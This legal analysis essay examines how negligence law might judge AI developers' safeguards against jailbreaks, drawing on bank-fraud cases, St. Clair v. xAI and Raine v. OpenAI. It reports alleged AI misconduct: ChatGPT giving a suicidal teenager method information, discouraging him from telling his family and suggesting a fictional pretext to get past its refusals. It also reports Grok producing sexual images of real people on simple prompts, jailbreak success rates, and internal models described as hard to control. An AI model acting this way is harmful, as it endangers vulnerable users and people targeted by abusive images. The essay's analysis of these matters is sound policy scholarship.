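| Vetted access for sensitive uses | Anthropic (Claude Mythos), OpenAI (cybersecurity work) |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Anthropic (Fable 5 to Opus 4.8), OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2) |
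| Bounties for jailbreaks | Anthropic, OpenAI (biology) |
| Outside assessors working inside the company | Anthropic (METR), OpenAI (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire) |

A safety framework is a document explaining which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and California and New York now require frameworks from the largest developers. A developer without one would be departing from custom. Having one is only weak evidence of reasonable care, because a company can write a vague framework or ignore a good one. A plaintiff can use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, but courts don't usually treat a company's internal policy as the legal standard, since that would lead companies to promise less.

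Filters on the most dangerous topics are common among the leading developers but differ considerably in strength and coverage. Vetted access and fallback are newer. A court might well decide that, like the tugs' radio receivers, they are in use at some firms but not yet customary.

Even wealthy companies differ in how they use bounties to find jailbreaks. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards. Google's reward program for AI vulnerabilities, as launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks, partly because Google thought other reporting channels suited them better. A plaintiff could argue that Google was careless, but would also have to show that a bounty would probably have uncovered the jailbreak that led to the injury.

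Giving outside assessors inside access is too recent a practice to be a custom. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. OpenAI announced its four agreements the following month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors have legal value because they make it harder for the company to overlook a serious weakness, or to tell a jury that it didn't know about one, though they don't stop jailbreaks directly.

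These practices mostly address catastrophes, so a developer could follow all of them and still fall below custom in how it handles a user who talks about suicide every evening for weeks.

### How far apart the developers are

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

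Since the technique was already in circulation, the result is some evidence about developers' basic competence. Several developers had trained their models to resist most uses of it, so this was clearly feasible. An American agency comparing American and Chinese products may not be perfectly neutral, and both sets of models are now old. But small differences in grading can't explain a gap of 86 percentage points on the same requests.

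FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard shows a similar spread among newer models. By its estimates, the two best-protected models would cost at least 45 times as much to break as the other two, so an average would not describe any developer's practice. A lawyer for the developer of a less protected model could argue that there was no custom to breach, but there was no custom in *The T.J. Hooper* either, and the tugs' owner was still held liable.

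Making the best score the legal minimum would be too simple, because the best-protected model may refuse more harmless questions or belong to a company with far more money. It may also be more dangerous without its safeguards, and so need better ones under the Hand formula.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot do most of the things in the table once people have downloaded a copy. If a capable user retrains the model to remove its refusals, the residual jailbreak rate for that user is close to 100%, however well the model scored before release.

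Ramakrishnan adds that even the developer may not know what it is releasing. A small amount of extra training or software can make a model considerably better at a task, and people may discover the best methods only after release, when the developer can't take the model back. A developer that hosts its model sometimes lets customers retrain it, which can also weaken safeguards, but the developer can watch for this and suspend the customer.

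An open-weight developer could argue, with some merit, that it belongs to a different trade with its own customs. Open release lets independent researchers study a model's internal workings in ways that hosted access does not, and it lets small companies and hospitals run models on their own computers. Requiring Anthropic's filters on every copy would amount to banning open release, a very large burden to impose through a jury verdict.

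But Hand wrote that a trade may never set its own tests. If firms could escape a precaution by choosing a method of distribution that makes it impossible, the most dangerous method would be the easiest to defend. A court would more likely hold both kinds of developer to the same standard of reasonable care but require different precautions from each. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI removed some dangerous material from the training data and retrained a copy to be as harmful as it could make it, to assess the worst case. Any developer that can afford to train a large model can run that test, and would have a hard time justifying a decision to skip it.

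The decision to release would then depend mainly on uplift. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one more adds little to what an attacker can do. If the new model is the first that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, good refusal training hardly matters, and the careful choice may be to keep the weights private. This puts a heavier burden on the first developer to release a capability than on those that follow, which seems right, although it also rewards waiting for someone else to go first.

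Product liability may be less useful here than negligence, which does not require a sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability would not cover many open releases, because their developers do neither.

### St. Clair v. xAI

A current lawsuit concerns a safeguard that was allegedly missing altogether. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She alleges that its chatbot Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations, and that the images spread on Musk's social media platform X. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she asked for the images to be removed and says xAI failed to take them down. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok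 deepfakes* (2026) reports that her claims include defective design and negligence.

Grok's image feature was at first available to paying subscribers, then opened to all X users in December 2025. Plaintiffs in a related class action say people simply typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes", and Grok posted the result publicly (KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse*). Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The estimate covers sexualized images in general, some of which may have been lawful.

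If those accounts are right, the users did not need a jailbreak, and xAI may never have meant Grok to refuse these requests. A legal standard based only on a jailbreak rate is therefore weak, because a developer could achieve a rate of zero by telling its model to refuse nothing. A court has to decide what a careful developer would have blocked before it considers how often the block failed.

The misuse was easy to foresee. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi) treats the case as a product design case and cites estimates that 98% of online deepfakes were pornographic by 2023 and that 99% of the people targeted in such pornography were women. St. Clair also seems to have a strong argument that preventing the misuse was feasible. xAI restricted the feature on January 8 and, just before she sued, confirmed that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothing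 (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*).

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence may limit her use of that change. A plaintiff can't use a precaution taken after an injury to prove negligence or a design defect, because that would discourage companies from fixing problems. The court may admit the change to prove that the precaution was feasible, but only if xAI disputes that. The rule doesn't limit evidence of the filters xAI already ran for weapons requests or the restrictions competitors put on their image tools. But the competitors' restrictions didn't always work. WIRED reported in December 2025 that users had got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

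The negligence claim could fail before a court considers whether there was reasonable care, because much of the harm from a fake sexual image is emotional, and negligence law rarely covers purely emotional injury. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to model behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Some of Grok's alleged conduct would fit that description, but the proposal is not yet law.

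So far the parties have mostly fought over where the case should be heard. In January the New York court denied St. Clair immediate relief but ordered xAI to explain why the court should not grant an injunction. It also asked why the suit did not belong in Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). xAI sued her in Texas, claiming she broke its terms of service by filing in New York, and she called that suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026)). In July the New York judge refused to pause the transfer while she challenged it in the Second Circuit (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). No court appears to have ruled on whether xAI took reasonable care.

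Another court may reach the question first. A federal judge in California has declined to pause the class action or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon brought the first state lawsuits over the images. They sued SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The company has denied liability in a separate suit by a British lawmaker (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*).

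### Could the whole industry be behind?

xAI's critics can point to competitors that did more. It is harder to show negligence when even the most careful developers may not be careful enough. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

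These worries don't show that the models already on the market have careless safeguards. A prudent company would hold back a model that its staff consider unsafe, and OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. But if a company released such a model anyway and somebody used it to cause an injury, the employees' warnings would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. Showing that a competitor had released something just as risky would do little to help the company's defense.

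A plaintiff would still have to identify what the company should have done. Hand could point to a cheap receiver that one towing line already supplied. If nobody knows how to make the strongest models safe, the only available precaution may be to delay them or limit who can use them. That is a much larger burden than buying a radio, so a court would want strong evidence of a serious risk before it found the entire industry negligent. But the delay may last only a few months, which could be a small burden compared with the harm from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid.

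Keeping a model inside the company does not end the duty of care. Anthropic told Axios that a model is not safe just because it is internal. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can cover risky internal use and the failure to protect a model from theft, neither of which product liability handles well. Industry customs for both are only starting to form, and outsiders can't easily see them.

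## Patco v. People's United Bank and how courts judge security against adapting thieves

Unlike a storm threatening a tug, people attacking a model study its safeguards and look for ways around them. Courts have dealt with such opponents in cases about online theft. The most useful for AI developers is *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, judged a bank's security after thieves had beaten it.

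### Six transfers that nobody checked

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay its staff. It always made these payments from its own offices, usually on Fridays, and the largest was $36,634.74. Its bank, Ocean Bank, ran software that gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, based partly on how much the transaction differed from the customer's habits. Patco's scores normally fell between 10 and 214, and the software's supplier considered any score above 750 high risk.

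On May 7, 2009, someone logged in with a Patco employee's password, answered her security questions correctly and sent $56,594 to people Patco had never paid before. The login came from an unfamiliar computer and internet address, and the bank's software gave the transfer a risk score of 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the score, the money went out the next day, and the thieves came back five more times.

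| Date (May 2009) | Amount | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $56,594 | 790 |
| 8 | $115,620 | – |
| 11 | $99,068 | 720 |
| 12 | $91,959 | 563 |
| 13 | $113,647 | 785 |
| 14 | $111,963 | – |

The court gave no separate score for the transfers marked with a dash.

Patco discovered the theft only because some payments were returned for invalid account numbers. The bank mailed notices of the returns to one of Patco's principals, who received the first on the evening of May 13. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83 of the $588,851.26, leaving Patco with a loss of $345,444.43. If someone had telephoned Patco immediately about the first transfer, the bank could have stopped the other five, which made up 90% of the money.

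### Why the bank's security was not good enough

Ocean Bank bought the better of the two security packages its supplier offered. The law firm Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) points out that the technology fully complied with federal guidance. The trial court ruled for the bank, but the First Circuit reversed.

The bank's software asked the security questions when a transaction looked suspicious or exceeded a dollar limit. The bank's worst mistake was lowering that limit from $100,000 to $1 in June 2008, which meant Patco's staff had to type their answers for every transfer. This gave keyloggers, malicious programs that record what people type, many more chances to capture the answers. It also made the risk scores almost useless, because a transfer that scored 790 now triggered the same questions as an ordinary payroll run.

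The supplier of the bank's scoring software had warned in 2005 against relying on frequent security questions. By May 2009 the bank had heard that keylogger fraud was rising, and it had suffered at least two similar frauds itself. Its staff could have reviewed high-scoring transfers or called the customer, and other banks were using devices that generated one-time passwords. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same package used manual review or some other extra measure. The court stressed that the bank's failures together, rather than any single one, made its security unreasonable.

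The judges therefore looked at which threats the bank knew about, which measures it could have used and how it ran its system. They did not ask what share of fraudulent transfers got through or set an acceptable rate. Two of the stolen payments scored below the supplier's 750 mark, but the court still counted those scores against the bank because they were far above Patco's normal range.

A developer could make the same kind of mistake with a good filter by making it so sensitive that the reviewers receive 50,000 alerts a day and stop reading them. The filter would catch more attacks when tested alone, but the protection as a whole would be worse.

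The test in *Patco*, though, came from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business payments that the states have enacted, and not from negligence law. Under Article 4A, a bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorized transfer. It can shift that loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides what is commercially reasonable, whereas a jury usually decides what is reasonable care. The First Circuit dismissed Patco's separate negligence claim because Article 4A already defined both sides' duties.

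Lawyers in a jailbreak case can cite *Patco* only as an analogy, but it is a fairly close one. The official comment to Article 4A explains that a procedure must be reasonable for that bank and that customer, but need not be the best available. Patco did not win outright. The court left open what Patco's own duties were and suggested that the two sides consider settling.

### The bank that offered a better lock

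In March 2010 thieves used a virus to take over an employee's login at Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for house buyers, and sent $440,000 to Cyprus. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank under the same Article 4A.

BancorpSouth had offered a safeguard called dual control, which required a second employee to approve each payment from a separate login. Choice Escrow declined it in writing when it opened the account. Four months before the theft, the company asked about blocking foreign transfers. The bank replied that it couldn't block foreign transfers alone and recommended dual control again. Choice Escrow refused because an employee was often alone in the office.

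The Eighth Circuit accepted that security that met the 2005 federal guidance might be inadequate by 2010, because thieves had learned to imitate a customer's computer. But BancorpSouth had responded to the new threat by offering dual control. The judges reasoned that perhaps one in a few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it, so two employees of the same company were unlikely to fall for the same scam. This estimate is the closest either court came to a failure rate, but it described the thieves' chances against one measure and did not set a limit the bank had to meet.

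Choice Escrow also argued that someone at the bank should have reviewed every payment. The judges rejected this, partly because BancorpSouth handled tens of thousands of wire transfers for about 400,000 accounts. Ocean Bank had a much easier task because its software had already flagged the transfers that needed review. A court is likewise unlikely to expect a developer to read a billion conversations, but it might well expect someone to read the few that the developer's own system ranks as most dangerous.

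The customer's refusal was central to the bank's victory. A developer could cite the case against a business customer that switched off a recommended filter and then lost money. The case would help much less against a bystander, who was never offered a choice.

### The duty to protect, and an order too vague to obey

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did apply negligence law to a security failure in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). According to the complaint, hackers stole the personal data of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim. He found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data and doubted that experts and juries could develop one. The first appeals court upheld the dismissal and saw no point in imposing heavy costs on employers when nothing could prevent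 breaches altogether.

AI developers could make both arguments about jailbreaks almost unchanged, but the arguments failed in *Dittman*. The state supreme court held that an employer that chooses to collect and store such data on internet-connected computers must use reasonable care to protect it. The law firm Saul Ewing Arnstein & Lehr notes that the hackers' crimes did not bar the suit. A judge who dissented in the first appeal had pointed out that a duty can be worth imposing even if it doesn't prevent every harm.

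The court also allowed the employees to sue over purely financial losses, because the duty did not depend on a contract. In Pennsylvania, this ruling could help someone who loses savings to a scam run with a jailbroken model. But UPMC had required its employees to hand over the data, and a stranger harmed by a chatbot's user has no such relationship with the developer. The court decided only that the suit could go ahead, so it did not have to say how good the security should have been.

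The Federal Trade Commission found that LabMD, a medical testing company, had protected patients' data badly, and ordered it to set up a reasonable security program. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the company's carelessness was an unfair practice but threw out the order. The court objected that the order set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*) and gave "precious little" guidance on how to comply (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order*, 2018).

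*LabMD* matters more to a plaintiff who wants a court to change a developer's safeguards than to one seeking damages. A company under an order needs to know in advance what will count as obeying it, while a jury that awards damages is judging what a company has already done. The decision therefore does not make negligence law too vague to use. An order to keep the jailbreak rate reasonable would probably fail. An order to keep it below 1% would be just as unclear unless it named the test, the attacker and the number of tries. A requirement that a person review certain alerts within 24 hours would be much easier to enforce.

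### Would a jury hear about jailbreak tests?

In federal court, the judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough before the jury can hear the testimony. In the leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed five considerations, none of them decisive: whether others can test the method, its error rate, peer review, the standards that control how experts use it, and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this check beyond scientific experts to those who rely on experience. Some states, including California and New York, have their own tests, so the result could depend on where the plaintiff sues.

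Benchmark scores do well on testability because another laboratory can send the same prompts to the same model and compare scores, provided the developer has kept that version. Others can replay any jailbreak in an expert red-team report, but they can't exactly repeat the search, because it depended on particular people's skill and luck.

A benchmark's error rate is how often its grader mislabels an answer. If the benchmark shows that 5% of attacks succeeded, that 5% is the jailbreak rate, and grading errors can badly distort a low rate unless people check the answers. A red-team report is rarely wrong when it describes a jailbreak and includes the full exchange. It is much less reliable when it reports that the team found nothing, and nobody knows how often teams miss something. This difference favors plaintiffs, who will usually be trying to prove that a weakness existed.

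Benchmarks also do better than red-team reports on peer review. Researchers have published the main benchmarks and criticized them in public, although that doesn't validate the results of a consultant who changes the settings for a lawsuit. Red-team reports are often confidential, and the developer may have edited any public version. A court could still admit them, since *Daubert* did not make publication a requirement.

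Neither benchmarks nor red-team tests have strong standards behind them, because experts still disagree about how to measure AI risks. A benchmark at least has prompts and scoring that are fixed in advance. A red team can make its test almost as well defined by recording its hours, its access to the system, its number of attempts and what it counted as success. A judge would have good reason to exclude testimony from an expert who recorded none of these.

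Whether a test is accepted depends on what the witness is using it to prove. The field accepts benchmark scores as a way to compare models, but an expert red-team report is closer to what it relies on to judge a deployed system.

Most judges would probably admit both kinds of evidence if the witness claimed no more than the test showed. An expert could tell the jury that a model gave dangerous answers in 12 of 100 conversations like the plaintiff's, but probably couldn't tell them how it scored on an unrelated topic.

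The plaintiff may not need an expert to introduce the developer's own test results, which are evidence of what the company knew even if the tests were crude. The Eighth Circuit also noted that expert testimony is only one way to establish an industry's standards. But even after admitting the evidence, the judge can end the case before it reaches a jury if no reasonable juror could find for the plaintiff on every element.

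### Proving carelessness after the attack

The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the injury. In *Patco* the court could rely on the supplier's warning, the bank's two earlier frauds and the risk scores. For a jailbreak, the equivalents would be bug reports, earlier test results and messages between engineers. Either side could also ask testers who don't know how the attack worked to examine the old system using only methods that were public when the developer released it.

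But the old system may no longer exist, because a developer can change its model, filters or thresholds every week. A test of December's version shows little about what happened in March. Patco had a similar problem when its consultant's antivirus scan deleted a file that might have shown what the malware had captured. The bank then argued that nobody could tell how the thieves had got in. A plaintiff's lawyer should demand early on that the developer preserve the exact version involved, including its instructions and filter settings.

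Secrecy raises the cost further. A court can order the developer to hand over its test results, and can keep the details from the public if necessary, but someone has to explain the results to the jury. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will sometimes struggle to find that person. Many independent testers used to work at the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and their organizations depend on those companies for access to models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

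An attack that nobody knew about at release is harder to blame on the developer. But a court could describe the attack narrowly, as one exact prompt, or broadly, as another attempt to disguise a harmful request. Choi notes that how an injury happens doesn't matter for causation if the developer should have foreseen that general kind of harm. Testers keep finding jailbreaks even in the best-protected systems, so a developer knows that some unknown method will probably work, which makes the speed of its response more important.

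Strong evidence of carelessness can also make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him. In another case, *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the judge reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. So a plaintiff might get a case to a jury, at least in some courts, without showing that a better filter would have stopped the particular jailbreak.

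### Is a jailbreak a malfunction?

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal, a plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the question of breach to a jury without expert testimony, though the jury could still find for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

His proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule for accidents that usually happen because someone was careless, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passerby. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. He expects these plaintiffs could usually find proof of carelessness without the rule, but the expense of finding it lowers the settlements they can get and may stop some from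 suing.

The harder a jailbreak is to carry out, the weaker the evidence it gives that the developer was careless. Suppose that one developer in ten is careless, and that a simple rewording gets past half of the careless developers' systems but only 1% of the careful ones'. If the rewording works on a system, there is an 85% chance that its developer was careless. Now suppose that a week of expert effort gets past all of the careless developers' systems and 90% of the careful ones'. A successful attack then raises the chance that the developer was careless only from 10% to 11%.

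Ramakrishnan offers two more exact definitions of a malfunction, and neither covers every jailbreak. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. That could include helping a user who openly says he wants to poison his neighbor. But if the user pretends to be a toxicologist, a human expert who believed him and helped would probably have committed no crime. Under the second, a model malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation. The public can reasonably expect a model not to comply with a harmful request just because someone asks twice. A clear expectation that no expert will ever jailbreak it is harder to claim, since developers openly admit that their safeguards are imperfect.

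He also suggests that judges should perhaps set a high bar for suits over information that has both good and bad uses. But he would allow a claim that the developer lacked readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a suicidal user's distress. So the malfunction rule seems best suited to easy jailbreaks with flagrant results. In other cases, the plaintiff should have to show what the developer did wrong.

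One objection is that plaintiffs who can skip this proof will uncover less about how AI companies work. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. He also expects most plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring much larger damages.

### The incentive not to test

The same evidence may expose developers to punitive as well as compensatory damages, which gives them a reason not to look for problems. Makers of other dangerous products have this incentive too, but Ramakrishnan points out that regulators often require them to test. He thinks the problem is worse in AI because the companies hold so much of the knowledge about its risks.

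Liability can even encourage developers to release models openly for download, which is riskier than hosting them. Victims may be able to use server logs to prove that an attacker used a hosted model, but they may never be able to show which model helped him if he used a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve this problem, because it would make the developer's care irrelevant, whereas under negligence the developer at least has to worry that a jury will consider the open release careless.

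Developers probably have less incentive to avoid testing for individual jailbreaks than for deeper flaws. A jailbreak can usually be fixed, which prevents injuries the developer might otherwise have to pay for, but a deeper flaw might be impossible to fix without delaying or withdrawing a profitable model. Test results can also help the defense. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI relies on having tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. Fear of lawsuits hasn't so far stopped developers from publishing unflattering results about their safeguards, though no court has yet used such results to find a developer negligent.

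Extra damages could discourage developers from remaining ignorant of the harm they might cause. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider them for a developer that injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable. He also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer was using, if it might have prevented the catastrophe. This would be much stricter than *The T.J. Hooper* and might make companies more reluctant to tell competitors about their best safeguards.

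Another approach is to reward care with protection from lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a possible compromise in which companies or a standards body would set best practices, and developers that met them would be largely safe from lawsuits. For a separate plan based on contracts, he recommends minimum disclosures about how models are trained and tested, and preferably a range of outside evaluators. Protection from lawsuits would make testing less risky for developers, but if it depended on a good score, they would have a reason to choose easy tests. The protection would work better if it depended on testing thoroughly, reporting the results and fixing any problems found.

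Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid bad news. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to give independent people the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers have done so properly.

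## Raine v. OpenAI and the user who gets around a safeguard

The user who allegedly got past the safeguards in *Raine v. OpenAI* is also the person who died, whereas in the bank cases thieves got past the security and their victims sued. OpenAI says he misused ChatGPT, while his family says he used it as OpenAI had designed it to be used.

### What the family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Those facts are undisputed, but most other claims about the case are still allegations or defenses because no court has yet weighed the evidence.

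The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC in October 2025, says that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later began confiding in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. By March he was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger and offered to help him write a note.

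The family makes two negligence claims. The first is that a careful company would have tested GPT-4o more thoroughly, stopped conversations about self-harm automatically, checked users' ages and offered parental controls. The second is that such a company would have warned families that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Two strict product liability claims rest on largely the same allegations, but they depend on ChatGPT counting as a product. The family also wants punitive damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

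Much of the complaint concerns changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI published these rules, so their wording is established, but their effect on Adam's conversations is not. From 2022, the rules listed self-harm among the content ChatGPT should refuse. In May 2024, OpenAI instead instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard, point them to crisis services and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations, where ChatGPT was to try to prevent imminent harm. The February rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

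The family says OpenAI removed a hard stop to keep people talking. They may be reading too much into the old rule, which covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm but did not necessarily cover a teenager saying that he feels suicidal. Continuing such a conversation can also be justified, because the user may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. That justifies listening but not supplying information about suicide methods, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT did both.

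A careful company also had options between a flat refusal and an open-ended conversation. The complaint cites a group of clinicians who proposed in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying it is not human and directing the user to people who can help. Adding such a message would cost almost nothing, although a user who has seen it many times may ignore it.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet no safeguard ended a conversation, alerted his parents or referred him to a person. If that is right, the flags resemble the risk scores that nobody at Ocean Bank read. The family would have to show that OpenAI had the scores at the time, because someone could have produced them later by running the messages through the software. The software also allegedly missed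 an alarming photograph that Adam sent on the last day, giving it a score of zero.

The complaint also alleges, citing press reports, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. OpenAI maintains that it tested the model thoroughly.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes this passage. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm or to bypass protective measures, and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

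OpenAI also says that it did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In the part of its answer quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says he also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

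The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

If the figure of 100 is right, it is some evidence of care, because a safeguard often worked. But it also means that the system detected that a teenager was in danger more than 100 times and, according to his family, kept giving him dangerous answers in between. The evidence of earlier risk factors supports an argument that Adam might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But OpenAI knows about his years of suicidal thoughts because he described them to ChatGPT, so the system had that information while it was answering him. His vulnerability is also not a defense in itself, because a defendant generally has to take the injured person as it finds him.

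Some older law favors OpenAI. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants such as psychiatric hospitals that have taken charge of someone. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The Raines can reply that they allege ChatGPT actively made things worse, rather than merely failing to help. Courts are much more willing to find a duty when the defendant is alleged to have made things worse.

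### Is a fictional pretext a jailbreak?

The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Adam sometimes got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying he needed the information for a story, a pretext ChatGPT had suggested to him. If a jury accepts that the idea came from ChatGPT, OpenAI will have difficulty describing the pretext as an attack on its safeguards.

"Jailbreak" is not a legal term, so a court would not need to decide whether a pretext of fiction or research counts as one. Engineers would call it a jailbreak if OpenAI meant ChatGPT to refuse the underlying request. The February 2025 rules treated disguised disallowed content the same as a direct answer, but self-harm was no longer on the disallowed list. OpenAI's intentions are therefore open to argument, and either possibility poses a problem for the company. If it meant ChatGPT to refuse, a teenager defeated the safeguard with a simple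 excuse, which suggests the safeguard was weak. If it was willing to give writers the information, ChatGPT was working as designed, and the jury would have to decide whether the design was careful.

The complaint is inconsistent about these two accounts. It cites OpenAI's admission that safeguards weaken over long conversations, but elsewhere calls that explanation a distraction from the decision to remove the old rule. The difference matters because, as with Grok, a failure rate doesn't show what the company should have told its model to refuse.

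A novelist might send exactly the same message as a suicidal teenager, and refusing both would burden the novelist. But OpenAI had more than that one message to go on. A librarian could reasonably believe a stranger who said he was researching a novel, but not a boy who had been telling her about his suicidal thoughts for months. The complaint alleges that OpenAI made the problem worse by instructing ChatGPT to assume the best intentions and not to ask users what they intended.

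A user's breach of the terms of use doesn't settle the matter either. A rule against bypassing safeguards is evidence that OpenAI expected people to try. Under California's Family Code, minors can cancel most of their contracts, and the heirs of a minor who has died can cancel them too, so the terms may not bind the Raines.

### Misuse, shared fault and accepted risk

A manufacturer must allow for predictable misuse of its product, which is why carmakers design for crashes that their customers cause. To win on misuse in a California product liability case, a defendant must show that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A negligence claim similarly depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

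OpenAI would have great difficulty meeting that test for a teenager asking about suicide. Its rules had covered self-harm since 2022. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week who died by suicide had probably talked to ChatGPT about it first. This was a rough guess based on how many people use ChatGPT, and he did not admit that it caused the deaths, but conversations about suicide were clearly not rare.

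Comparative fault is a more promising defense because it can succeed in part. In California, juries divide responsibility by percentage in both negligence and strict product liability cases, and a plaintiff can recover something even if the defendant bears only a small share. Each defendant also pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship, which are usually the largest part of the damages when a child dies. California does not compensate parents for grief. If a jury valued the non-economic losses at $10 million and assigned 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to Adam and 30% to other people, OpenAI would pay $5 million of them. The passage in OpenAI's answer about the people Adam turned to may be a first step towards dividing fault this way.

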